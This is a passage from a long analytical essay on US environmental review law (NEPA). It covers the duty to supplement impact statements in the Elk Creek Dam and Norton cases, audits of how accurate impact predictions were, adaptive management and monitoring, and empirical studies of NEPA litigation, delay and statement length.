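- The agency had already studied something similar. Opponents of new reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia pointed to the 2011 Fukushima accident, but regulators had already analyzed severe accidents at Vogtle.
- The claim was too general. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, opponents of a railroad project argued that a similar attack would make it hard to evacuate hospitals in Rochester, Minnesota. The court accepted the railroad regulator's view that the increased threat was a general one and not specific to this project.
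- The information did not undermine the original analysis. Residents near Boston's airport wanted more data on very fine particles before officials approved a taxiway, and the court replied that an agency could always gather more data.
- Common sense gave the answer. Traffic near New York's Tappan Zee Bridge already had the worst possible grade, so a redesigned interchange could hardly make it noticeably worse.
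- The agency would study the effects later. Ornithologists announced that they had detected ivory-billed woodpeckers, a bird that may be extinct, about 20 miles from the site of a new Florida airport, eleven days after its approval. The aviation agency assessed the likely harm to the bird, and the court accepted that it would review later construction separately.

The agency's response often decided the case. Agencies usually won if they documented their review, used qualified experts, answered the specific claim and explained their reasoning. Appeals courts disagreed about how much weight to give this work. Some first asked whether the agency had taken a hard look and then whether its conclusion was reasonable. Others asked only whether the conclusion was reasonable, and Smith and Kanatas found these courts much less likely to rule against an agency.

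The zebra mussel case also suggests that an agency does not have to look for new information. The court found no violation by a second agency, which had written the original statement for the dam, because nobody had told it about the mussels. An impact statement may therefore stay out of date until someone outside the agency finds and submits the evidence.

Smith and Kanatas argue the agency's side in licensing disputes, and part of their article advises agencies on lowering their legal risk. Their detailed account of the rulings covers only disputes that reached an appeals court and gives no overall success rate. An agency that quietly supplemented a statement when new evidence arrived would not appear in it. The article is good evidence of what opponents had to prove, but it gives little indication of how often agencies kept their statements current.

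### What happened to the dam

The Corps won in the Supreme Court but still could not finish Elk Creek Dam. In *Oregon Natural Resources Council v. Marsh* (1989), a short order issued that July, the Ninth Circuit confirmed that the unappealed parts of its earlier decision remained in force, including its ruling on the combined effects of the three dams. Burns (1994), in *Oregon Natural Resources Council v. Marsh*, wrote that the government's failure to appeal that ruling still baffled him.

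The Corps completed a second supplement in May 1991. In January 1992 it decided to finish the dam but run it without a "conservation pool", the lake that would have stored water for uses other than flood control. It then asked Burns to lift his order.

By this time more new information had come out. In 1991 a committee of the American Fisheries Society reported that the Rogue's wild coho salmon and summer steelhead were in danger of extinction. In November 1992 the Forest Service and the Bureau of Land Management concluded that even the unfinished dam was harming the river's fish by blocking them from miles of good habitat, and that finishing it under the new operating plan would not solve the problem.

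Burns found that the second supplement covered the combined effects of the dams, but that the Corps had not properly considered the new evidence on fish, which he judged significant and probably accurate. The Corps had written that fish might be able to pass the dam 77 to 91 percent of the time, without asking whether this was enough to keep the runs alive. About 44 percent of the upper river's coho spawning habitat lay above the dam.

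The new research also raised doubts about the hatchery, which the Corps had relied on since at least 1980 to make up for the dam's damage. Hatchery salmon can genetically weaken the wild population when they breed with it, so the hatchery could add to that damage.

In April 1995 the appeals court judged the second supplement more strictly than Burns had. It held that the Corps had still not complied with the order to study the combined effects, according to ELR's summary, *Oregon Natural Resources Council v. Marsh* (1995). That year the Corps told Congress that it would look at options for managing the unfinished dam. Congress then directed it to let fish pass through the site, according to a later Corps news release.

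Crews blasted a notch through the dam in the summer of 2008 under a $7.9 million contract. WaterWatch's *A creek runs through it* (2008) describes how fish could then swim upstream again, after 16 years in which workers had trapped the adults at the dam. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers planned to leave most of the dam standing in case it ever received permission to finish construction.

None of this proves the 1985 memo right. The two biologists worried mainly about warm water and disease in chinook salmon, while the later evidence concerned blocked migration, lost habitat and hatchery fish, mostly for coho and steelhead. The Supreme Court may have been correct that the Corps had answered the memo adequately.

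The timing mattered more, because on its original schedule the Corps would have finished the dam in the late 1980s, before the fisheries report of 1991. The evidence could still count in 1994 because a court had stopped construction over a different flaw, leaving a federal decision to make. In this case, court review after the fact kept the Corps from relying on an old analysis, but it did so almost by accident and after the public had paid for a third of the dam.

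### *Norton* and the end of the duty

A later case, about off-road vehicles in Utah, was decided on the first condition in *Marsh*, that federal action must remain to be taken. The Bureau of Land Management manages about 23 million acres in Utah, almost half the state. It writes long-term plans for how people may use each area, and approving a plan requires an impact statement.

Off-road driving then grew quickly, and by the early 2000s some 42 million Americans took part each year, more than twice as many as two decades earlier. Nationwide sales of all-terrain vehicles roughly doubled in five years, to almost 900,000 in 2003. The vehicles compact the soil and disturb animals. The Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance and other groups sued in 1999, arguing, among other claims, that the increase was significant new information and that the bureau had to take a hard look at whether to supplement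 its environmental analyses.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the federal action was the approval of the plan, and "that action is completed when the plan is approved". The Corps had still been building a dam in *Marsh*, but in Utah no federal action remained that could require a supplement, however much the use of the land had changed. The bureau would need a new analysis only if it amended or revised a plan.

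The groups also relied on a plan in which the bureau said it would monitor one area and close it "if warranted". The Court held that the groups could not enforce this statement as a binding promise. Scalia predicted that the bureau would write much vaguer plans if judges enforced such statements. This is plausible, given how agencies had changed their impact statements once judges began to review them.

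Together, the two cases mean that the duty to supplement a statement can end when a project's real effects begin to show. Once a dam is running, biologists can count the fish, but the agency may have no federal action left to take, so the strongest evidence that the statement was wrong is likely to arrive too late to require a correction. The main exceptions are projects that an agency builds in stages, as on the Rogue, and those that later need a new permit or a revised plan. For other projects, anyone who wants to know whether the predictions came true has to rely on monitoring.

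The Court's reasoning is consistent with the purpose of an impact statement, which is to inform a decision. If no decision is left, a supplement has no use. But the bureau could still have closed damaged areas to vehicles or revised its plans, and a fresh analysis might have helped it choose. The Court in effect treated leaving a plan alone as no action, which makes it easier for an agency to do nothing.

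Legal Planet's *The problem of stale NEPA reviews* (2013), an environmental law blog commentary by someone who had played a small part on the environmental groups' side in *Norton*, argues that this gives agencies a dangerous incentive to leave old approvals closed so that they never have to update the analysis behind them. Its example is uranium mines near the Grand Canyon, which companies wanted to restart decades after officials had reviewed them, although scientific knowledge and mining methods had changed since. In February 2013 the Ninth Circuit allowed one mine to reopen without a supplement because no further federal action was necessary. A new review might have led to stricter or looser conditions, but the agency had a reason to avoid it either way.

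### Would a wider duty keep decisions open forever?

In *Marsh*, Stevens gave the main argument for limiting the duty to supplement. If an agency had to supplement its statement whenever new information appeared, he wrote, it would always be waiting for updates that would be out of date by the time it decided. This problem affects any project that takes years to plan. If biologists publish a new fish count every autumn and a supplement takes more than a year to write, an agency that had to address every count would never finish. Opponents could also stop a project indefinitely by producing one new study after another.

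Smith and Kanatas add that even deciding whether to write a supplement can become a burden. If judges expect the same depth of analysis as in the original statement, an agency has to write something close to a second statement to show that no supplement is needed. Smith and Kanatas therefore think the court in the zebra mussel case may have asked too much of the Corps.

This argument justifies the requirement that new information be significant. Both sides in *Marsh* accepted a rule of reason, and neither asked for a supplement every time a study appeared. Agencies won most of the later disputes, which suggests that courts can apply such a limit without halting projects.

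Delay is a weaker reason for ending the duty once an agency has approved a project, because a new analysis need not hold anything up if the dam is already running or the vehicles are already on the land. There are other reasons for a cutoff. Reviewing every land plan whenever the land's use changed would take staff away from other work, and a company that had built a mine under a valid permit would reasonably want to know the permit was final.

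A narrower duty could avoid most of these drawbacks. For instance, an agency might have to compare the actual effects with its predictions every five years, and the permit would stay in force unless the agency decided to change it. The Council's 1981 advice came close to this, because it covered ongoing programs as well as projects that had not yet begun. But it was only advice, and after *Norton*, environmental groups could not use NEPA to make the bureau update its analysis of a land plan it had already approved.

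## 1987 to 2011: checking the predictions after projects were built

By the 1980s federal agencies had published thousands of environmental impact statements that predicted effects on water, wildlife, traffic and jobs. Hardly anyone looked at whether the predictions had come true. The few researchers who checked called their studies audits. They compared predictions from old statements with whatever measurements they could find at the finished projects.

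### What the audits found

*Forecasts and environmental decisionmaking* (Culhane, Friesema and Beecher, 1987) is the best-known American audit. Friesema and Culhane had reported in 1976 that agencies used their statements to argue for projects. The 1987 audit examined 239 predicted effects from 29 statements chosen as a representative cross-section. Only 30 percent of the effects, or about 72, were close to the prediction without qualification. Almost as many counted as accurate mainly because the prediction was so vague that it fitted what happened. Relatively few predictions were wrong, and even fewer effects were a complete surprise. The imprecise forecasts and the quality of the data still available years later limit how much these results can prove.

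Ralf Buckley published an Australian audit in 1991. According to the trade magazine Canadian Consulting Engineer, he reviewed 181 impact statements and found the predictions less than 50 percent accurate. This figure may be the share of predictions that came true or a measure of how close the average prediction came to the measured effect, so it is hard to compare with the American 30 percent. The magazine also quotes Joanne Treweek, who wrote about ecological assessments, as saying that the lack of monitoring had "greatly hampered the development of predictive methods".

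Another Australian study, *Environmental auditing*, covered artificial waterways in Western Australia and had encouraging results. It checked separately whether developers had met the regulators' conditions, whether the predictions were accurate, and whether the assessment process as a whole had worked. The three results can differ, since a developer may dredge a canal exactly as promised and still end up with stagnant water, or skip a promised measure and do no harm.

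The most detailed figures come from Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, who examined 865 predictions for 28 British projects. They visited sites, interviewed people and read project documents. They could test 488 of the predictions, and judged 383 of these accurate or nearly accurate and 105 inaccurate. They could not test the other 377, mainly because data were lacking, the wording was vague or ambiguous, or the timing was wrong. (Nobody can test a prediction about a road's tenth year in its third.)

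About 79 percent of the testable British predictions were right or nearly right, but these accurate predictions made up only 44 percent of all the predictions. If every untestable prediction had also been accurate, the share would have been 88 percent, so the true figure could lie anywhere between 44 and 88 percent.

The American and British researchers also treated vague predictions differently. Culhane and colleagues counted many as accurate and explained why, while Wood and colleagues excluded them as untestable. If the British team had followed the American practice, its share of accurate predictions would have risen even though the predictions were no better.

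Wood and colleagues found only six effects that nobody had predicted. There may have been more, because people mostly measure what they expect to change, and an unexpected effect can easily go unrecorded. EIANZ, a professional institute for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, describes a similar pattern in the wider research, with assessments rarely missing an effect altogether but often overstating or understating its size.

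Little American research has added to the 1987 audit. *Toward NEPA performance* (Emerson, Baldwin and colleagues, 2022) found very few studies of how well US reviews perform, and most of those either asked experts for opinions or examined no more than a dozen or two statements. Even research on whether NEPA reduces harm may rely only on predictions. In one study the paper cites, covering 16 oil and gas projects, the expected damage fell substantially between the draft and final statements. The agencies may well have improved these projects, but both damage figures are forecasts.

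On this evidence, the agencies' predictions were seldom provably wrong, but a large share of them could not be checked.

### Why vague predictions are safer to write

Suppose the agency planning a dam writes that the dam "may cause some reduction in salmon numbers". That statement will be true whether the run falls by 2 percent or by 60. If the agency instead predicts a fall of 10 percent within three years, an opponent's biologist can attack the model behind the number before the agency approves the dam, and anyone who counts the fish later can show that the agency was wrong. The agency gains little by taking this risk, because judges who review an EIS do not check whether its predictions came true.

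A very vague statement has legal risks too, because a court may decide that the agency did not look hard enough at the salmon. But the agency can reduce that risk without committing to a number, by adding pages about the life cycle of the fish, the history of the river and the design of the ladder.

EIANZ reports that practitioners also tend to leave out how uncertain they are, sometimes because they do not realize it and sometimes because they want to look confident and avoid challenge. A prediction can be both vague and overconfident. "The effect on salmon will be minor" sounds certain, but no fish count could refute it unless the agency has defined "minor."

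Nobody can learn much from a prediction that vague. If an agency predicts that a fish run will fall by 10 percent and it falls by 30 percent, the agency's biologists can look for the mistake. The fish ladder may be too steep, or they may have made the original count in an unusually good year. They can then correct the forecast for the next dam. If the agency had predicted "some reduction", the prediction would count as correct, and the agency could reuse it unchanged in the next EIS. The Army Corps of Engineers could test its computer model at Lost Creek Dam in 1979 because its earlier forecasts were specific enough to compare with measurements.

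A prediction can be useful without being exact. A forecast that a fish population will fall by between 5 and 15 percent allows for uncertainty, but a fish count can still prove it wrong.

### Karkkainen's critique

Some critics of NEPA thought it weak because it only required a procedure, and others thought it slow and expensive. In *Toward a smarter NEPA* (2002), the law professor Bradley Karkkainen traced both complaints to NEPA's requirement for a comprehensive forecast before a project begins. Such forecasts are always inexact, so opponents can dispute them, and agencies protect themselves in court by writing more. This produces a large, costly document from which readers learn little. Once the project is running, NEPA does not require anyone to check whether the forecast came true.

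Karkkainen also examined how agencies avoid writing an EIS. Suppose a road would destroy ten acres of marsh, a significant effect. The agency can promise to create ten acres of new marsh nearby, conclude in a short environmental assessment that the remaining harm is not significant, and skip the EIS. Lawyers call this conclusion a mitigated finding of no significant impact.

Critics complained that these findings violate the spirit of full disclosure. Karkkainen pointed out that they also do some good. He compared the EIS to a "penalty default", a legal term for a rule so unattractive that people work to avoid it. Under *Robertson* an agency may approve almost any harm that it discloses, but the cost of an EIS gives it a reason to reduce the harm so that it can avoid preparing one.

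The benefit depends on the mitigation working. If the new marsh dries out, the road has caused a net loss of ten acres, and the agency never wrote the full statement that a loss of this size requires. The public may never hear about it, because nobody has to check whether the marsh survived.

Karkkainen proposed that NEPA should require monitoring after a project begins, and that agencies should change mitigation measures that turn out not to work. He wanted them to treat environmental performance as something to manage throughout a project's life, so that they would find their errors systematically. (The European Union's AI Act later included a monitoring duty of this kind for high-risk AI systems.)

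The audits support Karkkainen's argument about disclosure better than the rest of his case. Wood and colleagues could not test more than two-fifths of the British predictions, even when they tried. Most of the predictions they could test were right or nearly right, so a forecast can be inexact and still help an official choose.

A duty to monitor could also lead agencies to leave figures out of their predictions, because they would know someone was going to check them. Justice Scalia similarly expected land plans to become vaguer if judges enforced them. The duty would probably have to require measurable predictions as well.

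### How adaptive management works

Karkkainen's proposal draws on adaptive management, in which an agency approves a project while some effects are still uncertain, measures what happens, and adjusts. The method works best when the agency commits in advance to what it will do if monitoring gives a particular result. Schultz and Nie (2012) call these commitments triggers in *Decision-making Triggers, Adaptive Management, and Natural Resources Law and Planning*.

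For the imaginary dam, a plan might look like this:

1. Before construction, biologists count the salmon that swim past the site each year and find an average of 10,000.
2. The EIS predicts that 9,000 a year will still get past the dam by using a fish ladder.
3. The agency sets a threshold of 8,000 fish a year, averaged over three years.
4. A camera at the top of the ladder counts the fish.
5. If the average falls below the threshold, the agency must release 10 percent more water during the spawning run. If this has not worked after three more years, it must build a second ladder.

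Suppose the camera counts 8,600 fish in the first year, 7,700 in the second and 7,100 in the third. The average is 7,800, below the threshold, so the agency has to release the extra water. Over the next three years the counts are 7,900, 8,500 and 8,800. These average 8,400, so the agency does not need the second ladder. It has also learned that its original prediction of 9,000 was too high, and it can use a lower figure for the next dam.

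The agency still has to check whether the dam caused the decline, because salmon spend much of their lives at sea and a bad season there reduces the run on every river. It could compare the run with one on a nearby river without a dam. If that run fell from 5,000 to 4,800 in the first three years, a drop of 4 percent, conditions at sea probably caused only a small part of the 22 percent drop at the dam.

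Choosing a threshold is partly a judgment about how much harm is acceptable. With a threshold of 5,000 fish, half the run could disappear before the agency had to act. Averaging over three years keeps the agency from overreacting to one bad season, but the salmon may decline for three years before it responds.

Such plans pose a legal difficulty because NEPA requires a prediction before the decision, while an adaptive plan leaves part of the decision until later. Glicksman and Page (2021), in *Adaptive Management and NEPA*, try to reconcile the two through clear goals, baseline measurements, triggers, monitoring and planned adjustments. In the dam example, the EIS could examine the extra release of water in advance, including the effect on the cities that would lose it. People in those cities could then object before construction.

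### What agencies actually had to monitor

For NEPA's 25th anniversary, the Council on Environmental Quality asked supporters and critics with experience of the act how well it was working. Its study, *The National Environmental Policy Act* (1997), reported that agencies in most cases collected no long-term data on their projects' actual effects and did not generally check whether mitigation worked. The study described the old approach as "predict, mitigate, and implement", and most participants wanted agencies to monitor and adapt as well.

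The courts had generally found no duty to monitor in NEPA itself. The Council's 1978 regulations contained a narrow one, which required an agency that based its decision on an EIS to adopt a monitoring and enforcement program "where applicable for any mitigation". For other monitoring, the regulations provided only that agencies "may" check that their decisions were carried out and "should do so in important cases". Agencies had to give the results to anyone who asked.

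The binding part therefore covered promises to reduce harm but not most predictions. At the dam, the agency would have had to monitor the fish ladder, but not whether the reservoir silted up at the predicted rate. An agency that promised no mitigation did not have to monitor anything.

By 1997 the Army, the Department of Energy and the Bureau of Land Management, three of the five agencies that produced the most environmental reviews, included monitoring in their NEPA guidelines. In *Norton*, the Supreme Court later held that the bureau's promise to monitor land in Utah was unenforceable.

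The Council said in its annual report for 1987–88 that it would issue guidance on mitigated findings, but the guidance did not come out until 14 January 2011. By then many agencies relied on these findings. Legal Planet's *New CEQ Guidance on NEPA & Mitigation* (2011) explained that agencies did not always carry out the promised measures, and that when they did, they might not monitor the results or might not let the public see them.

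The Council on Environmental Quality's *Appropriate Use of Mitigation and Monitoring* (2011) accepted mitigated findings, but called monitoring essential in important cases where the finding depended on the mitigation. It asked agencies to give each measure a measurable result, a start date and a duration, and to check whether the measure was carried out and whether it worked. For the dam, they would check whether the contractor built the fish ladder and whether salmon climb it. Agencies should also promise only measures that they had the legal power to carry out and could expect to have the money for, and disclose when the money might run out.

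Under the guidance, the agency should consider a supplemental statement if mitigation failed while some federal action remained. If no action remained, a supplement might not be appropriate, and the guidance recommended only that later reviews of similar projects take the failure into account. That advice fits the limit the Supreme Court had set in *Norton*.

The guidance was, in its own words, "not legally enforceable". It restated the existing duty in the regulations and could not add to it. It cited the Army as an example because the Army's own regulations made its mitigation commitments binding. Other agencies could have written similar regulations. Canada had gone further in its 1992 assessment act, under which follow-up programs were meant to verify predictions and measure how well mitigation worked.

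The American rules have since weakened. The binding clause ended when the Council withdrew its regulations, and the Council now lists its 2011 guidance, *Memorandum for Heads of Federal Departments and Agencies*, as withdrawn on its web page. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program counts 18 guidance memos in the Council's June 2026 withdrawal. According to the Department of Energy, the Council plans to review them and may reissue some.

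### The cost of monitoring

Monitoring can be expensive, as it was at the Flower Garden Banks, coral reefs in the northwestern Gulf of Mexico near areas where the Minerals Management Service leased the seabed to oil companies. The agency banned all drilling activity on the reefs and required companies drilling within four miles of them to pipe their waste down to near the sea floor, away from the coral. It wrote these conditions into the leases, along with a duty to monitor, and changed them as it learned more.

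According to the 1997 study, the long-term monitoring program at first cost more than $1 million a year. After several years, the results showed that drilling was not damaging the coral, so the agency reduced the monitoring it required at production sites. It kept watching the reefs and found that anchors from fishing boats and commercial vessels were badly damaging them. An environmental group and agency staff installed 12 moorings so that boats could tie up without dropping anchor. The annual cost of monitoring eventually fell to about $125,000.

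In this case the agency could relax a rule it no longer needed and deal with a threat from boats instead of oil. But the reefs were exceptional, and their monitoring had support for more than 20 years. Spending $1 million a year to check a small bridge would make no sense, and even $125,000 might be too much. A sensible rule would require more monitoring where the possible harm is large or the prediction is especially uncertain.

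Some commenters on the draft of the 2011 guidance feared that detailed mitigation planning would make reviews more complex and agencies less flexible, according to the Council's notice, *Final Guidance for Federal Departments and Agencies* (2011). Supporters of adaptive management expected the opposite. The 1997 study argued that agencies could start projects earlier and save a lot of money if they accepted more uncertainty in the first analysis and corrected the project later.

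The Forest Service tried this because thousands of its grazing permits were due to expire at the end of 1995, and it could not analyze each piece of land separately in time. In a pilot project on six national forests, it grouped permits that affected the same ecosystem, set environmental thresholds, and planned to monitor the land and adjust. The pilot is evidence that the old method had become unworkable for grazing permits, but it was still under way when the study came out, so it could not yet show whether the new method saved money.

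An agency also gets the savings from a shorter EIS immediately, while the monitoring depends on budgets that Congress has not yet passed. If the fish camera loses its funding in the fourth year, the agency will have done less analysis without completing the monitoring that was meant to make up for it.

### Postponing the hard choices

An agency can also use an adaptive plan to avoid a difficult decision. Officials who do not know whether salmon will survive a dam can approve it and promise to adjust later. Five years later, the cities depend on the reservoir, and releasing more water is much harder politically than choosing a smaller dam would have been at the start. The court in *Calvert Cliffs* had warned of the same problem with finished nuclear plants.

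The 1997 study recommended adaptive management only where permanent damage is unlikely, the agency can modify the project once it has begun, and there is a chance to repair past harm. A grazing plan can meet these conditions, because the Forest Service can remove cattle and let the grass recover. A dam meets them only in part. The agency can change how much water it releases, but it cannot easily restore a flooded valley, and it cannot bring back a salmon run that has died out.

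Courts have rejected some plans that left too much for later. A case review by the Environmental Defense Fund (2018) describes two such rulings from 2006. A judge in Idaho struck down a Forest Service plan that did not explain how the agency would monitor. A judge in New York rejected an Army Corps of Engineers plan that had no monitoring and gave too little assurance that the mitigation would work. In 2014 a court in Washington upheld a Bureau of Land Management plan that had measurable standards, a monitoring program and detailed mitigation.

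These rulings concern what a plan must contain when the agency adopts it. Making the agency follow the plan years later is harder, but an agency can bind itself. If the permit for the dam only promises to adjust the flow "if warranted," the operator can argue every year that nothing needs to change. That argument is difficult to make if the permit requires more water whenever the three-year average falls below 8,000 fish.

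## 2001 to 2025: what counts of lawsuits show about delay, length and quality

Many people who write environmental impact statements blame the courts for their length and caution. The Supreme Court and Congress took up the same complaint when they narrowed court review in 2025 and 2026. The argument has five steps, and each needs its own evidence:

1. An agency can lose in court because its statement leaves something out. Researchers could test this by sorting rulings according to the flaw the judge found.
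2. Officials therefore add material that the decision does not require. A test would compare similar projects that differ in how likely someone is to sue.
3. These additions make statements longer. Page counts can show growth, but researchers would have to allow for larger projects and for the demands of other laws.
4. A longer statement costs more to revise. This needs figures on what supplements cost and how long they take.
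5. Agencies therefore leave a statement alone when the facts change. Here researchers would need a list of projects whose circumstances changed, and a record of what each agency did.

Most of the research since 2001 has concentrated on how often people sue, who wins and how long the cases last.

### How often opponents sue

*Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race 2020) gives the lowest estimate of how often opponents challenge NEPA decisions in court, based on figures that agencies reported to the Council on Environmental Quality. People filed 1,499 NEPA lawsuits between 2001 and 2013, or about 115 a year. Agencies made roughly 51,000 NEPA decisions a year in that period, so opponents challenged about one in 450. The estimate is rough because nobody counts all the decisions, and about 95 percent of them are categorical exclusions for minor actions.

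Full statements end up in court much more often. Ruple and Race found that judges ruled on the adequacy of 16.1 percent of final statements. From 2005 to 2013, the years with data on results, judges found 6.9 percent of final statements inadequate. Neither figure includes settled lawsuits.

The lawsuit rate is higher still for large construction projects. Bennon and Wilson (2023), in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, examined 355 projects with statements completed between 2010 and 2018. Opponents challenged 100 of them, or 28 percent, in court, and 89 of the 100 faced a NEPA claim. The lawsuit rate was 64 percent for solar projects, 50 percent for light rail, 38 percent for wind and 26 percent for new highways. Bennon and Wilson object to using the one-in-450 figure for such projects, because most of the decisions it counts are routine exclusions.

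In July 2025, Resources for the Future's *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court* reported that nearly a third of solar projects and half of wind projects with full statements faced lawsuits. The institute's database, described in its *How Long Does It Take?*, contained 32 such solar projects and 16 such wind projects from 2009 to 2023, so about ten solar and eight wind projects faced lawsuits. Bennon and Wilson's solar share is twice as high, but they had only 22 solar projects, covered fewer years and also counted lawsuits under other laws.

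Few NEPA decisions lead to lawsuits, but big projects often do, so someone writing an impact statement for a pipeline has good reason to expect a lawsuit.

### Who wins, and how long it takes

The Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank that wants to reform permitting, and lawyers at Holland & Knight studied 387 appeals court cases from 2013 to 2022. *Understanding NEPA Litigation* reports that agencies won about 80 percent of them. On average, 4.2 years passed between publication of the environmental document and the end of the appeal. Agencies won 71 percent of the energy cases, for which the institute put the average delay at 3.9 years. The institute concluded that NEPA litigation "overwhelmingly functions as a form of delay".

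The 4.2-year average includes the time before anyone sued. A project can also continue during a lawsuit unless a judge stops it, and Ruple and Race counted only 128 lawsuits between 2001 and 2013 in which plaintiffs obtained a temporary order. Investors may still hold back money while a court could cancel the approval, so some of that time is real delay, but the average alone doesn't show how much.

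Appeals are also an unusual group of cases. Legal Planet's *Collecting useful data on NEPA* points out that most lawsuits begin in a trial court, and a count of appeals misses those that end there. Ruple and Race included every stage and found a lower success rate for the government, which won 63.3 percent of the outcomes and lost 18.6 percent. The rest were settlements or other outcomes.

Breakthrough counted about 39 appeals a year from 2013 to 2022 and reported a 56 percent increase over the rate for 2001 to 2015. The National Association of Environmental Professionals (NAEP) found 234 appeals court opinions for the same ten years, or about 23 a year, compared with 22 a year from 2006 to 2012. The increase Breakthrough reported may therefore come from a difference in counting.

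In *The Procedural Hangover*, the Breakthrough Institute later expanded its research to more than 1,400 trial and appeals court cases. This filled part of the gap, but Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (2025) objected that the study still left out unchallenged projects. Without them, a researcher cannot tell what the lawsuits changed.

### Why slow projects end up in court

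Suppose an agency plans two dams. One would flood an empty valley, and its review takes three years. The other would block a salmon river above a city, and its review and the lawsuit that follows take eight years. The features of the second dam that made people want to sue also required more fish surveys and harder negotiations from the start, so the lawsuit did not cause all five extra years.

This is the selection problem, and it affects any comparison between projects with and without lawsuits. The comparison can also err in the other direction, by understating the effect of litigation. Officials at the first dam may have spent a year guarding against a lawsuit that never came, and the gap between the two dams would not include that year.

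Bennon and Wilson found that projects with lawsuits were more likely to be canceled, even after they accounted for project type. The lawsuits may not have caused the cancellations, since a badly planned project could both attract opponents and lose its funding.

Bennon and Wilson also found that the sectors with the most lawsuits often had the shortest reviews. Solar projects took an average of 2.4 years to complete the NEPA process and new highways took 9.6, although opponents sued over solar projects more than twice as often. Bennon and Wilson suggest that private solar developers lose money while they wait, so they accept greater legal risk. Highway agencies spend public money and can keep revising a statement to avoid a lawsuit. But highways differ from solar farms in their engineering and funding too, and Bennon and Wilson acknowledge that they cannot separate these causes.

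Ruple and Race saw a similar pattern among agencies. The Forest Service took a median of 2.9 years per statement and drew 1.4 times as many lawsuits as expected from the number of statements it produced. The Federal Highway Administration took 6.9 years and drew 0.3 times the expected number. Ruple and Race warn that faster reviews could lead to more lawsuits and cancel out the time saved. But with only eight agencies to compare, the relationship between speed and lawsuits was not statistically significant.

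A better study would compare similar projects before and after a change in the law that exposed only some of them to lawsuits. If delays or statements then grew longer for the exposed projects than for the protected ones, that would be much stronger evidence that exposure to lawsuits was the cause.

### Longer statements, and a recent reversal

Environmental impact statements have grown much longer since the early 1970s. In the summer of 1971, state highway departments drafted 423 statements, according to Bennon and Wilson. Most had fewer than 15 pages, and only six had more than 85. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2018)* (2020) measured 656 final statements and found an average of 661 pages and a median of 447. Appendices added another 1,042 pages on average.

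Only 7 percent of these statements had 150 pages or fewer, the normal limit in the 1978 regulations. The Council's page counts included summaries, lists and other material exempt from the limit, so the 7 percent figure understates compliance. For 2018, the Council also counted the main text separately. The main text averaged 489 pages and was 150 pages or shorter in 19 percent of the statements.

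Some of the growth in length was probably an improvement, since an agency can hardly describe a highway's effects in 15 pages. The mix of projects also changed. Agencies completed 1,776 statements in 1976 but only 577 in 1984, partly because they tried to keep projects below the threshold for a full statement. If the smaller projects dropped out, the average length would have risen even without defensive writing.

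The Council listed other reasons for long statements, including technical complexity, the requirements of other laws and the needs of several agencies working together. It also wrote that concern about lawsuits may affect length "in some instances". It did not measure any of these effects.

The agencies that face the most lawsuits do not write the longest statements, which is evidence against fear of lawsuits as the main cause of length. The Forest Service faced 35 percent of all NEPA lawsuits between 2001 and 2013, but its final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged 486 pages, well below the government average. The Army Corps of Engineers faced about half as many lawsuits as its output would suggest, and its statements averaged 740 pages. The Corps' long statements may have protected it from lawsuits, or its dams and harbors may take more pages to describe than a timber sale.

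Statements can also get shorter while the courts apply the same law. R Street Institute (2021) reports that the median length peaked at 490 pages in 2016 and dropped to 312 in 2019. President Trump's 2017 order that agencies finish statements within two years may have contributed. R Street cautions that shorter statements could do as much harm as good, because agencies with quick reviews tend to face more lawsuits.

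Reviews have become faster as well. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) covers 1,903 statements. The median time from the notice of intent to the final statement fell from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.2 years in 2024. In 2024, agencies finished 41 percent of statements within two years. These medians are lower than the familiar average of 4.5 years partly because a few very slow reviews raise an average but hardly affect a median. The Council also measured only to the final statement, whereas the older figure ran to the record of decision. It did not try to explain why some reviews took longer.

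### What practitioners say about defensive writing

Bennon and Wilson explain that judges usually accept an agency's technical conclusions but are much less forgiving when a statement leaves out an effect or an alternative. The Ninth Circuit ruled against the Corps over Elk Creek Dam partly because its statement had a gap on the combined effects of three dams. Opponents therefore look for subjects the agency has missed.

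It is less clear that omissions are more likely than other flaws to lose a case in court. The law professors David Adelman and Robert Glicksman found, in a study that Bennon and Wilson summarize, that no type of claim was especially likely to succeed. But the common claims concerned missing alternatives, combined effects and mitigation, so most were at least partly about omissions.

The evidence that officials respond by adding material comes mainly from officials and people who work with them. In 1997 Susan Smillie and Lucinda Swartz described agency lawyers asking for more and more information to make a statement "litigation proof". Later researchers found that avoiding lawsuits was a prominent concern at the Forest Service's round tables in every region. In a 2010 survey, Forest Service officials often ranked the likelihood of a lawsuit, public controversy and political attention above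 the likely environmental effects when they decided whether to write a full statement. This is good evidence that officials think about lawsuits, but the survey covered which kind of document to write, not how long to make it.

The closest thing to a test is an early, unpublished dissertation on the Corps, which Bennon and Wilson cite through a later book. It found that staff put more than twice as much effort into statements for controversial projects as into others. Corps districts that had already faced NEPA lawsuits also put in well above the average effort, but they may have had more difficult projects, so this comparison has the same selection problem. Extra effort may also improve a statement rather than pad it, for example if a lawsuit leads a biologist to spend another month counting fish.

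To show that lawsuits made statements worse, researchers would have to judge the content of the added pages, not just count them. For instance, they could read statements from districts with and without a history of lawsuits and mark which sections were relevant to the choice between alternatives.

### What lawsuits changed on the ground

Supporters of court review argue that it catches real failures. Ruple and Race cite Adelman and Glicksman's finding that environmental plaintiffs won 35 percent of their NEPA cases in trial courts, against 16 percent for other plaintiffs. If environmental groups sued mainly to cause delay, they would probably lose more often than other plaintiffs. Ruple and Race infer that groups with little money save it for strong cases.

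The Breakthrough Institute draws the opposite lesson from appeals over forest projects. Ten groups filed 67 percent of these challenges and won only 23 percent of their cases. The institute estimates that the lawsuits they lost added an average of 3.7 years. In the cases they won, however, courts found fault with the agency. Whether correcting those reviews justifies the delays to other projects depends on how much damage the corrections prevent, which a win rate does not measure.

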